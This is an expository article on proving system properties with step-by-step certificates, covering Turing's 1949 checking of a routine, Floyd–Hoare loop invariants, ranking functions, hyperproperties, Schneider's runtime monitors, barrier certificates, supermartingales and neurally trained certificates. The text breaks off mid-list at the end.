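# Inductive invariants and certificates: checking a global property one step at a time

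## How can checking single steps establish something about a whole run?

In computer science, an inductive invariant is a statement about a system that is true when the system starts and that no single step can make false. Proving those two facts shows that the statement holds at every moment of every run, however long, without anyone having to watch a run. Engineers use inductive invariants to prove that programs and circuits never do certain forbidden things, and researchers now look for something similar in the reasoning and actions of AI systems.

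Alan Turing described the idea in a short talk in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer. The printed paper contained several transcription errors, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected text in 1984. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces it. Turing compared checking a program to checking this sum:

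```
  1374
  5906
  6719
  4337
  7768
 -----
 26104
```

A reader has to check the sum in one sitting, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. But suppose whoever did the sum also wrote down each column's total without carries: 23, 29, 17 and 34, from left to right. Then four people can check one column each. The person with the second column confirms that 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29 without knowing anything about the other three. A fifth person finishes by adding 3974 (the last digits of the totals) and 22130 (their first digits, moved one place to the left) to get 26104.

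The column totals are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with a result, a program or a run that lets a checker confirm a stated property. The checker is the person or, more often now, the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. It doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the totals, because a wrong total fails the check on its own column.

Turing wanted programmers to do the same for their routines by writing down assertions about the states that the machine can reach. The checker could then verify the assertions "in any order and quite independently". Explaining why these separate checks are enough requires a few definitions.

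### States, runs and the three conditions

A state is everything about a system at one moment that can affect what it does next. For a program, this means the values of its variables and its current place in the code. A transition system consists of a set of states, the permitted starting states, and the permitted steps from one state to the next. A run, or trace, is a sequence of states produced by taking permitted steps from a starting state. One state may have several permitted steps, for instance because a user chooses the input, so a system can have many runs. A state is reachable if some run visits it.

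The state has to record everything in the past that could affect the next step. Otherwise, nobody could judge a step from the states before and after it. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, calls a system that meets this condition history independent.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up at a definite point in a run. "The account never goes over its limit" is a safety property, but "the payment eventually arrives" is not, because after any finite wait the payment might still come. The simplest safety properties have the form "P holds in every reachable state", where P is a condition on a single state.

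To prove such a property, find a second condition on states, the candidate invariant *I*, and check three things:

1. Start: every starting state satisfies *I*.
2. Step: if a state s satisfies *I* and the system permits a step from s to t, then t satisfies *I*.
3. Goal: every state that satisfies *I* also satisfies P.

A condition that passes the start and step checks is an inductive invariant. Names vary, and *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) uses initiation, consecution and safety for the three checks.

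The start, step and goal conditions suffice by induction on the length of the run. A run of zero steps consists of one starting state, which satisfies *I* by the start condition. Now suppose that every run of n steps ends in a state satisfying *I*, and take any run of n + 1 steps. Without its last state t, it is a run of n steps, so it ends in a state s that satisfies *I*. A permitted step leads from s to t, so t satisfies *I* by the step condition. Hence every reachable state satisfies *I* and, by the goal condition, P. This also covers runs that never end, since each state in them comes after a finite number of steps.

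The step condition concerns only pairs of neighbouring states, and none of the three conditions refers to a whole run. Induction extends the conclusion from single steps to whole runs, and that argument has to be made only once for all systems.

### A worked example: the ledger

Suppose a ledger tracks a budget of 100. Its state is a pair (spent, pending), which starts at (0, 0). "Order a", for an amount a ≥ 0, adds a to pending and is allowed only if spent + pending + a ≤ 100. "Settle a", for 0 ≤ a ≤ pending, moves a from pending to spent. One possible run is to order 60, settle 40, order 40 and settle 60, which takes the state through (0, 60), (40, 20) and (40, 60) to (100, 0).

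The property to prove, spent ≤ 100, is true, but using it as its own invariant fails. The state (90, 50) satisfies it, but settling 50 from there gives (140, 0), which does not. So the step condition is false for this choice of *I*.

The state (90, 50) is a counterexample to induction, a state that satisfies the proposed invariant but has a step leading outside it, whether or not any run reaches that state. No run reaches (90, 50), because the ledger would have had to accept orders totalling 140. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, explains more generally that if a property holds in all reachable states, every counterexample to induction must be unreachable, since otherwise one more step would take a real run into a violation. *täkōFormal* (2026), which applies the method to programmable memory hardware, calls such a counterexample spurious. It does not mean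 that the system is wrong, only that induction cannot prove the property as it stands.

The step condition has to cover every state that satisfies *I*, including unreachable ones, because working out which states are reachable is the very problem the method is supposed to avoid. If a property is true but not inductive, it can be strengthened by adding conditions until the whole is inductive. For the ledger, let *I* be "spent + pending ≤ 100 and pending ≥ 0". The start and step checks are as follows.

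| | spent + pending ≤ 100 | pending ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 ≥ 0 |
| After "order a" | The new sum is spent + pending + a, and the rules permit the order only if this is at most 100 | pending + a is a sum of two non-negative numbers |
| After "settle a" | (spent + a) + (pending − a) = spent + pending, so the sum stays the same | pending − a ≥ 0, because a ≤ pending |

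The goal condition takes one line. Since pending ≥ 0, spent ≤ spent + pending ≤ 100.

That line also depends on "pending ≥ 0". Without that condition, "spent + pending ≤ 100" still passes the start and step checks, so it is an inductive invariant, but it does not imply the property. For example, the state (120, −20) satisfies it with 120 spent. The condition is easy to forget because anyone who has used a ledger knows that pending amounts are not negative, but the three checks use only the conditions written in *I*. Lamport warns that mathematicians tend to skip such conditions as obvious, and that uninteresting corner cases of this kind cause many of the errors in programs.

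A stronger statement can be easier to prove because *I* occurs twice in the step condition. With a stronger *I*, we must prove more about the state after the step, but we can also assume more about the state before it. For the ledger, the stronger assumption is enough to prove the stronger conclusion. *I* could also be "spent + pending ≤ 100 and spent ≤ 100", which passes all three checks because nobody can settle more than the pending amount.

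If P holds in all reachable states, there is an inductive invariant that implies P. The set of reachable states is one, because it contains the starting states and no step leads out of it. The hard part is describing that set, or a convenient larger one, with a formula that someone can check. The ledger's *I* describes a larger set, which harmlessly includes (−5, 20) even though no run makes spent negative.

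Finding the formula can take more thought than it does for the ledger, where the rule for orders nearly states it. Lamport gives a harder example, a program called Increment. N processes share a variable x, which starts at 0. Each process reads x into a private variable t, then, in a separate step, sets x to t + 1 and stops. Two processes may read the same value before either writes, so the final x can be anything from 1 to N. The upper limit, that x ≤ N when all processes have stopped, is true but not inductive. The formula allows a state in which one process has still to write and holds t = N, while all the others have stopped, and that process's write makes x equal to N + 1.

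The repair uses D, the number of processes that have stopped, which does not appear in the property. The invariant is that x ≤ D, and that t ≤ D for every process that has read but not yet written. When a process reads, it copies x into t, so t ≤ D follows from x ≤ D. When it writes, x becomes t + 1 and D goes up by one, so t ≤ D before the write gives x ≤ D after it. At the end D = N, so x ≤ N.

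*Understanding IC3* quotes Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's advice to prove small invariants one after another wherever possible, using those already proved to prove the next. This works for the ledger because each half of its invariant is inductive alone. Neither half of Increment's invariant is inductive alone, so the two must be proved together.

### Assertions in flowcharts and programs

Turing's program computed n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. An outer loop counts with r and keeps a variable u equal to r!. To get from r! to (r + 1)!, the program saves r! in v, and an inner loop repeatedly adds v to u, counting with s. During the inner loop, u = s · r!. Adding v once more gives s · r! + r! = (s + 1) · r!, so the formula also holds for the next value of s. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre writes the routine for a modern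 verification tool, with u = s · r! as the inner loop's invariant.

Historians disagree about how much of this Turing had. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, credits him with using invariants, while Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, find assertions in the paper but no loop invariants. Turing's table of what each storage location holds includes the value s · r!, but, as Morris and Jones noticed, it lacks the inequality r ≤ n. Without that inequality, u = n! at the exit does not strictly follow from u = r!. Leaving out "pending ≥ 0" is the same kind of omission.

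The talk had little effect at the time. In the discussion the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the word "induction", and Turing stood by it. Eighteen years later Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, rediscovered the method and made it formal. Floyd drew a program as a flowchart, with a command in each box and arrows for the flow of control, and attached a proposition about the program's variables to every arrow. If control enters a command by an arrow whose proposition is true, it must leave, if it leaves at all, by an arrow whose proposition is true. By induction on the number of commands executed, a program that starts with a true proposition can only finish with a true one.

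Floyd's method uses many assertions instead of one invariant, but *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) shows that it agrees with the three conditions. Once the state includes a variable for the arrow where control currently is, Floyd's annotations amount to one inductive invariant. This invariant is a conjunction with one clause for each arrow: if control is at that arrow, the arrow's proposition holds.

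The programmer also does not have to annotate every arrow. Floyd observed that if the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop are marked, a machine could fill in the others. Moore makes this precise in *Inductive Assertions and Operational Semantics*. A state between two marked points satisfies the invariant if running the program forward from it leads to a marked point whose assertion is then true. A proof obligation is a single logical statement that someone must prove for one step or one piece of code, and a program with a single loop leaves three of them. The assertion in the loop must hold when the program first reaches it. If it holds and the loop repeats, it must hold again after that iteration. If it holds and the loop ends, the desired result must follow.

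Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text. It uses triples, now written {P} c {Q}, with a precondition P, a command c and a postcondition Q. A triple means that if P is true before c starts, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Each way of building a program has its own rule. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. For x ≤ 10 to be true after x := x + 1, x + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before. For two commands in a row, the postcondition of the first serves as the precondition of the second. A proof about a large program therefore follows the structure of its text and divides into separate proofs about its parts, which Lamport gives as the reason Hoare's version became the standard one.

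The rule for loops contains the induction:

```
if      {P and B}  S  {P}
then    {P}  while B do S  {P and not B}
```

If one pass through the loop body S preserves P whenever the loop test B is true, then any number of passes preserves P, and when the loop stops, B must be false. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and then, while y ≤ r, subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The loop invariant is x = r + y · q. It holds at the start because x = x + y · 0. One pass preserves it because (r − y) + y · (q + 1) = r + y · q. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, so r is smaller than y, and q and r are the quotient and remainder.

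Hoare let the variables be any non-negative whole numbers, so y may be 0. The loop then subtracts 0 each time and never ends, but every line of the proof is still correct because a triple covers only executions that finish. Proving that a loop finishes requires a ranking function, a measure that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

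## Which properties of a run can be turned into step checks?

The start, step and goal checks prove that a condition holds in every reachable state. Many requirements have a different form: that a loop finishes, that a program sends no message after reading a secret file, or that its public output does not depend on a secret. Checks on single steps can prove these too, but the certificate then must contain more than an invariant.

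### Safety and the language of assertions

A condition that holds in every reachable state always has an inductive invariant that implies it. Cousot (1990), in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*, calls this proof method semantically complete, meaning that it always applies. However, a checker needs the invariant written as a formula, and the chosen language may be unable to express a suitable one.

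Suppose a language has formulas that can use 0, adding one, subtracting one and equality, but not addition. A program starts with two whole numbers a and b and copies a into x. One loop then runs b times, adding 1 to x each time, and a second loop runs b times, subtracting 1 from x each time. The program always ends with x = a, which the language can express. But a proof also needs an assertion that x = a + b between the loops, and no formula in the language can express it. Cousot discusses a language with this gap, called abacus arithmetic.

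With a richer language, the difficulty is proving the statements about numbers that the checks produce. Once formulas can contain both addition and multiplication, no mechanical proof system can prove every true statement about whole numbers without also proving false ones.

Stephen Cook set both difficulties aside and asked whether Hoare's rules themselves lack anything. His relative completeness theorem of 1978 makes two assumptions, as Apt and Olderog explain. The first is that a proof may use any true formula of the assertion language as an axiom. The second is that the language is expressive, meaning that for every precondition P and program S, some formula describes exactly the states in which S can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules can prove every true triple about programs built from assignments, sequences and while loops.

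Most of the work in proving the theorem is finding the loop invariants. Clarke later obtained them directly by using a mirror-image definition of expressiveness. Take a loop "while B do S" that should end with Q true, and let R describe the states from which the loop, if it finishes, ends with Q true.

- If the triple {P} while B do S {Q} is true, then every state that satisfies P also satisfies R.
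- If R and B are both true, one pass through S leads to a state from which the rest of the loop still ends with Q true, so R survives the pass.
- If R is true and B is false, the loop stops at once, so Q must already be true.

This definition of R refers to complete executions of the loop, so although the theorem guarantees that a formula exists, the formula may be long and hard to find. Expressiveness is also not necessary, since Bergstra and Tucker found cases where Hoare's rules prove every true triple even though the language is not expressive.

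### Liveness and ranking functions

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite part of a run can violate it. An invariant cannot prove such a property alone, because a run that goes round in circles forever may satisfy the invariant at every step. The certificate also needs a ranking function. For a loop with test B, invariant *I* and ranking function t, the conditions are:

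1. If *I* and B are true, one pass through the loop body leaves *I* true.
2. If *I* is true, t is a whole number and at least 0.
3. If *I* and B are true, one pass through the loop body makes t smaller.

If t is n when the loop begins, it can fall at most n times, so the loop ends after at most n passes.

Hoare's division loop subtracts y from r as long as y ≤ r, and r itself can serve as the ranking function. For 17 divided by 5 the values are:

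| Passes completed | q | r | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | no |

The old invariant, x = r + y · q, is too weak for this proof. Apt and Olderog add r ≥ 0 and y > 0. The loop preserves r ≥ 0 because it subtracts y only when y ≤ r, and r decreases on each pass because y > 0. If y is 0, r stays the same and the third condition correctly fails.

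The ranking function only has to give an upper limit on the number of passes. Here it starts at 17, although the loop needs only three. Another version of the rule requires the measure to fall by exactly 1 on each pass, so whoever writes the proof has to know the number of passes in advance.

Sometimes no whole number is large enough to be the ranking function's starting value. Suppose a program waits for a user to type any whole number k and then counts down from k to 0. Every run ends once the user has typed a number, but the ranking function's value before that would have to be larger than every possible k. The ranking function can instead use pairs of whole numbers, which are compared by their first number and, if those are equal, by their second. Its value starts at (1, 0), moves to (0, k) when the user types k, and then goes through (0, k − 1), (0, k − 2) and so on to (0, 0). Each pair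 is smaller than the one before, and no sequence of such pairs can decrease forever.

A ranking function shows that steps of a certain kind cannot continue forever, but a transition system permits steps without forcing any to happen. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes an hour clock by its starting state and its steps, which also allows a clock that stops for good at three o'clock. The paper rules this out with a separate condition, that the clock never halts while a step is possible. A proof that a payment eventually arrives needs a similar condition on whoever handles the payment.

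### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

Invariants and ranking functions together cover more properties than they may seem to. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and represent a run that finishes by repeating its last state forever. A property is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set, and a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation in the set.

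A property P can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite beginnings can each be continued into a member of P. The liveness part contains P and every sequence outside the safety part. A sequence in both parts must therefore be in P.

We still have to check that the liveness part is a liveness property. For any finite sequence, if some continuation is in P, that continuation is also in the liveness part. If no continuation is in P, all of them are outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

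For example, "the alarm sounds until someone resets it" combines the safety property that the alarm does not stop before a reset with the liveness property that a reset eventually happens. The requirement that a program finishes with the right answer combines Hoare's triple with termination. Alpern and Schneider show that if a system has at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, but splitting a property that way would leave nothing to prove with an invariant.

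### Properties that depend on the past

"No message is sent after a secret file is read" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite step. But the state at that step may not show that a secret file was read earlier. Adding a history variable solves this, because it records something about the past without affecting what the system does.

Suppose a program starts with its network connection open. It can send messages while the connection is open, close the connection permanently, and read the secret file only after the connection is closed. Its state is a single variable, open, which is 1 or 0. We add two history variables that start at 0. The variable read becomes 1 when the program reads the file, and leaked becomes 1 if the program sends a message while read = 1. The property that the program never sends a message after reading the file is now a condition on single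 states, leaked = 0.

This condition is not inductive. The state with open = 1, read = 1 and leaked = 0 satisfies it, and sending a message from there makes leaked equal to 1. So strengthen it to "leaked = 0, and if read = 1 then open = 0". The start check holds because read and leaked are both 0. There are three kinds of step:

- Sending requires open = 1. By the invariant, read must then be 0, so leaked stays 0.
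- Closing the connection sets open to 0, which cannot break either condition.
- Reading sets read to 1, but the program can do this only when open = 0.

Adding the variables `read` and `leaked` is harmless because the old state and the step determine their new values. Every run of the original program remains, with values for these variables filled in.

Checking this property takes only one or two bits of memory, but others need much more. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a variable x that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. Checking that requires storing a sum that may grow without limit. Schneider expected the policies of real systems to need only modest memory.

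### What a monitor can enforce

The rule about messages and secret files comes from Schneider's paper, where a monitor applies it to a running program. The monitor keeps the variable read, checks each step before the program takes it, and stops the program if the step would send a message while read = 1. It needs no invariant because it checks only the steps that occur in that run. A proof covers every run in advance, so the program needs no monitor for that property.

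Schneider showed that a monitor that can only observe a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. This follows from three restrictions. The monitor must judge each run separately because it cannot observe the program's other possible runs. It cannot allow a forbidden beginning, even if later steps could make the run acceptable, because the run might end there. And if it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

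Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. Guaranteed delivery is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually, and a monitor cannot bring that about by stopping the program.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than N seconds for the resource", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is N execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit is exceeded.

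Schneider's positive results also hold only if the monitor sees every relevant step and the program cannot alter the monitor's variables. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. If the monitor's definition of "send" omits one, the program can use it to send the secret without breaking the rule as written.

Monitors that may also insert or suppress steps can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. In the seller example, such a monitor would need to be able to make the delivery itself.

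### Choices that the system settles later

Other proofs need information about the future. This happens in proofs that a detailed description of a system implements a simpler one, its specification. The usual tool is a refinement mapping, which assigns a state of the simple system to each state of the detailed one. The mapping must send starting states to starting states, and each step of the detailed system must become either a permitted step of the simple system or no change. If these start and step checks hold, every run of the detailed system looks from outside like a run of the simple one, as far as safety is concerned.

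Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991), describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the implementation chooses each value as it displays it. An observer cannot tell them apart. But after three values have been displayed, the specification's state contains the other seven and the implementation's state does not, so no refinement mapping from the implementation to the specification exists. Adding a history variable does not help, because it records only the past and the missing values have not been chosen yet. In his note on the paper, Lamport credits Jim Saxe with discovering a simple example of this problem.

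Abadi and Lamport's solution was the prophecy variable, an extra variable that contains a guess about the future. Lamport and Merz later introduced a simpler kind. They illustrated it with a system that receives whole numbers and, after each one, outputs the average so far. Another version can also discard a number before processing it. Only the outputs are visible, so both versions look the same from outside.

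To prove that the discarding version implements the plain one, we match its states to states of the plain version. When the discarding version has just received 7, the right match depends on what it will do next. If it will process the 7, the match is the state in which 7 has arrived. If it will discard the 7, the plain version should still be waiting, because it cannot discard numbers. The current state does not determine which will happen.

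The prophecy variable p predicts whether the system will process or discard the next number. The system may process a number only if p is "do" and discard one only if p is "undo". After either step, p is set to either value again. The mapping sends states with p = "undo" to the plain version's waiting state and otherwise copies the number that has arrived. So when p = "undo", receiving and discarding a 7 leaves the plain version's state unchanged, and when p = "do", the two versions receive and process the 7 together.

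A wrong guess does not invalidate the proof. For each run of the original system, the extended system has a run in which every guess comes true, and the proof needs only that run. Some runs of the extended system get stuck because a guess never comes true, but their visible behavior is the same as that of runs that stop early, which the original system already allows.

In theory, adding history and prophecy variables is almost always enough to make a refinement mapping possible. Abadi and Lamport proved that this works when one specification implements a simpler one, if three technical conditions hold. One condition is that any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the simpler specification's hidden state. In practice, their prophecy variables were hard to use, and Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define one for a realistic example.

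A later result by Hesselink removes the three conditions by putting a prediction of the entire run into a single constant. Lamport and Merz point out that this defeats the purpose, because the proof is then about whole runs and only looks like a proof about steps.

### Properties that compare runs

Suppose a program has a secret input and a public output, and changing the secret must never change the output. In one run the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. This could happen if the program always prints 1, which is harmless, or if it prints the secret. We can't tell which from this run alone, because we also need to know what the program would have printed if the secret had been 0.

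In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs. One of their examples is a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Checking this limit requires looking at the runs together, because a slow run may be acceptable if enough others are fast.

Two runs are enough to expose a leak if they have the same public inputs, different secrets and different public outputs. We can use step checks to rule out such pairs by building a new system from two copies of the old one, so that each new state is a pair of old states. Both copies start with the same public input and any two secrets. "The two public outputs are equal" is then an ordinary safety property of the new system, and an inductive invariant can prove it.

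A program with a secret k, a public input p and an output o that starts at 0 first sets m to k + p and then sets o to m − k. Two copies of it run in lockstep, and the second copy's variables are written k′, p′, m′ and o′. The invariant that the public values agree, p = p′ and o = o′, is not inductive, because the last step can break it. For example, if k = k′ = 1, m = 7 and m′ = 9 before that step, the outputs become 6 and 8. No run reaches that pair of states, so it is a counterexample to induction, and the invariant needs the extra condition that m − k = m′ − k′ once both copies have set m. The condition holds after the first step because m − k = p, m′ − k′ = p′ and p = p′. The last step copies the two differences into o and o′, so the outputs agree.

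In a program this small, one copy would also be enough, because a proof that o always ends up equal to p rules out a leak. With two copies, the invariant only has to relate them, so nobody has to work out what the program computes. For a large program, that may be much harder than showing that both copies compute the same thing. The copies can also run one after the other, with renamed variables, instead of side by side. Either way, comparing outputs may miss the leak that occurs when a program finishes for some secrets and runs forever for others.

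Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if k finite runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is equivalent to a safety property of k copies of the system. In their example, a secret is divided into k shares, and the system must never output all k shares, even across different runs.

The theorem does not cover some hyperproperties. If the same system must protect secrets divided into any number of shares, no fixed number of copies is enough. Other hyperproperties require certain runs to exist. Under generalized noninterference, any two runs must have a matching third run that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. No finite collection of runs can refute this, because the missing run might be one that nobody has looked at yet. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the method of copies to a larger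 class, which includes every hyperproperty they had seen that expresses a security condition. Their method does not cover requirements on probabilities, but *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) uses paired copies for one such requirement, differential privacy.

Removing runs from a system can also break a hyperproperty, although it never breaks a property of single runs, because the remaining runs still satisfy it. Consider a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit are kept, the system always reveals it. An engineer who fills in a choice that the specification left open may therefore create a leak, even though each of the system's runs was already permitted.

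### One assertion for each process

Copying a system makes its state larger, and systems with many processes already have large states. If each of N processes can be at four places in its code, there are 4^N combinations of places, before counting any other variables. In *Local Proofs for Global Safety Properties* (2009), Cohen and Namjoshi look for one assertion per process rather than one formula that describes all the combinations. Each assertion may mention only the shared variables and its process's local variables. Together, the assertions must form an inductive invariant that implies the desired property.

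These restricted assertions cannot prove every true property. In Cohen and Namjoshi's example, processes share a lock x, which is 1 when free. A process waits until x = 1, sets x to 0, enters its critical section and later sets x back to 1. No two processes are ever in the critical section or about to release the lock at the same time, but the method cannot prove this even when there are only two processes.

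Process 1 may be in the critical section when x = 0, so its assertion has to allow that. The assertion for process 2 has to allow the same for process 2. Together, the two assertions allow both processes to be in the critical section at once. Neither assertion can express that x is 0 because of the other process, since that depends on the other process's local state.

A shared auxiliary variable, last, supplies the missing information by recording the number of the process that most recently took the lock. The assertion for process i is then that process i is in the critical section or about to release the lock exactly when x = 0 and last = i. Processes 1 and 2 cannot both be there, because last would have to equal both 1 and 2.

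Every step also preserves the assertions. Just before process i takes the lock, x is 1, so no process is in the critical section. Afterwards, last = i, so only process i can be there. When process i releases the lock, x becomes 1, and no other process is in the critical section because last was i.

A proof needs shared auxiliary variables when it depends on a connection between the local states of different processes that the existing shared variables do not record. The proof of Lamport's Increment program also depends on such a connection. The clause for each process compares that process's t with D, the number of processes that have stopped, and D cannot be computed from x and that process's own variables.

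Owicki and Gries showed that adding history variables to the shared state always makes up for the restriction. Lamport showed that sharing every process's local variables also does, though this gives up much of the benefit of separate assertions. Cohen and Namjoshi share only some facts about local variables, which their program chooses from the states where a proof attempt fails. For the lock with two processes, the program needs four yes-or-no facts, which record whether each process is in its critical section and whether each is about to release the lock.

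They also proved the lock correct without any auxiliary variable by writing one assertion for each pair of processes. The number of assertions then grows with the square of the number of processes, but in some of their experiments this method was still faster than using single-process assertions or computing all the reachable states.

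## What certifies a system that acts by chance or moves continuously?

An invariant divides states into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and the step check compares each state with the next. A moving car has no next position, because there is always another position between any two. Systems that act by chance do have next states, but if some sequence of chance outcomes can lead to an unsafe state, every inductive invariant has to include that state. For both kinds of system, a certificate can instead assign a number to each state, and the step check then concerns how that number changes.

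### Barrier certificates for continuous motion

Suppose the temperature T of a room drifts towards 20 degrees at the rate −(T − 20)/10 degrees per minute. It starts between 18 and 22 degrees and must never reach 30. Let B(T) = (T − 20)² − 25. At the start B is at most −21, and at 30 degrees or more it is at least 75. B changes at the rate 2(T − 20) · (−(T − 20)/10) = −(T − 20)²/5, which is never positive. So B never rises above −21, and the room never reaches 30 degrees.

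This B is a barrier certificate, a method that Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced for safety proofs. Its conditions are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state x.
3. At every state, the rate of change of B along the motion is at most 0.

The invariant is B ≤ 0, and the third condition replaces the step check. The rate of change of B is the sum, over all coordinates, of the slope of B in that coordinate times the coordinate's speed. The equations of motion give these speeds, so the rate can be calculated without solving the equations. If outside disturbances affect the motion, the third condition must hold for every permitted disturbance.

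The third condition is stricter than necessary, because only the border B = 0 matters. For example, T − 25 rises while a cold room warms up, but the temperature is falling at the border, 25 degrees. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore also give a version that requires a rate of at most 0 only where B = 0. As printed, that version is too weak. Let x move right at speed 1, and let B = x³. The rate at the border x = 0 is 3x² = 0, so the condition holds, yet x travels from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where B is positive. Requiring a rate strictly below 0 at the border fixes this, as Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) do in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*.

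It is easier to search for a function that satisfies the stricter version, because the average of two such functions also satisfies it, so standard convex optimisation applies. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a program can look for a polynomial B for which the quantities that must not be negative are sums of squares. In the room example, the negative of the rate is (T − 20)²/5, which is a square.

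Prajna and Jadbabaie also cover systems that both change continuously and jump, such as a room whose heater switches on and off. Each heater mode gets its own function, and switching modes must never take the value from at most 0 to positive.

### Lyapunov functions for stability

Without the −25, the function in the room example is V(T) = (T − 20)², which is a Lyapunov function. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system returns to a resting point. V is 0 at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls as the system moves. A barrier certificate needs no resting point and its value may stay constant, so it does not show where the system ends up. A Lyapunov function also provides barriers without extra work. V never rises, so a room that starts with V ≤ 4 can never reach V = 100.

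Lyapunov functions resemble ranking functions, but their values are real numbers, which can fall forever. The room's temperature, for example, gets closer and closer to 20 degrees without reaching it. Falling values don't guarantee convergence, since the sequence 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on always stays above 1. For systems that move in steps, a common condition requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction at each step. If the fraction is a tenth, V is below 1% of its starting value after 50 steps.

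### Supermartingales for chance

For a system that acts by chance, V is a non-negative supermartingale if it is never negative and, at every state, its expected value after one step is at most its current value. The expected value is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

If V is also at least 1 at every unsafe state, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(start), the value of V at the start. To prove this, let the system stop as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, which does not affect whether it reaches one. Let p be the probability that it does so within n steps. The expected value of V never rises, so after n steps it is still at most V(start). At that point V is at least 1 on runs that reached an unsafe state and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least p. Therefore p ≤ V(start). This holds for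 every n, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most V(start).

Consider a fair random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 10. It starts at 2, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at 0 or 10. We want to limit the chance that it reaches 10. No invariant can rule this out, because eight steps up in a row lead there. Let V(x) = x/10. It is never negative, and V(10) = 1. From any x between 1 and 9, the expected next value is

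½ · (x + 1)/10 + ½ · (x − 1)/10 = x/10,

so V does not rise on average. The chance of reaching 10 is therefore at most V(2) = 0.2. Here the bound is exact, because the walk is certain to stop eventually, the average of V stays at 0.2, and V ends at either 0 or 1.

The condition that V is never negative is as easy to overlook as "pending ≥ 0" was for the ledger. If the fair walk can continue below 0 instead of stopping there, x/10 still starts at 0.2 and still does not rise on average, but the walk is certain to reach 10 eventually.

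The check also depends on having the right probabilities. If the walk goes up with probability 0.6, the expected next value is x/10 + 0.02, so the check fails, and the true chance of reaching 10 is about 0.57. If it goes up with probability 0.4, V passes but the bound is loose, since the true chance is about 0.02. Nobody can check the condition by watching one run, because a single step can raise V without violating the condition, as a step from 2 to 3 does when it raises V from 0.2 to 0.3.

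*Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) applies this kind of bound to continuous random motion, again using convex optimisation when the system is polynomial. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, extend the method to any requirement that is unaffected by shifting a run in time, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger". They prove that there is always a certificate that gives a lower bound on the probability of meeting such a requirement. The bound can be exact if the system has finitely many states, and otherwise as close to exact as desired.

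### Neural networks as certificates

Few systems have a certificate as obvious as x/10, so researchers train neural networks to compute the function, often together with a second network, the controller, that steers the system. Testing the result on sampled states may miss failures between them, so a checker usually tries to prove the conditions over the whole region of interest. If it finds a state where they fail, that state goes into the training data and training resumes. A state where the step condition fails is a counterexample to induction.

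Many checkers compute bounds over boxes of states. Suppose a checker must prove that x − x² ≤ 0.3 for all x from 0 to 1. A crude bound takes the largest x and the smallest x², which gives 1 − 0 = 1, too large to prove the claim. But if the checker cuts the interval into 20 equal pieces, the same crude bound is at most 0.3 on every piece, and the proof succeeds. With 20 pieces per coordinate, a function of two coordinates needs 400 boxes, and a function of eight needs 25.6 billion. Checkers reduce this number by using tighter bounds and splitting only the boxes where the bound fails.

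Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, measured the growth on simulated machines. They trained small controllers, with eight neurons in each hidden layer, together with Lyapunov functions. The condition was that V shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. Some of their results are:

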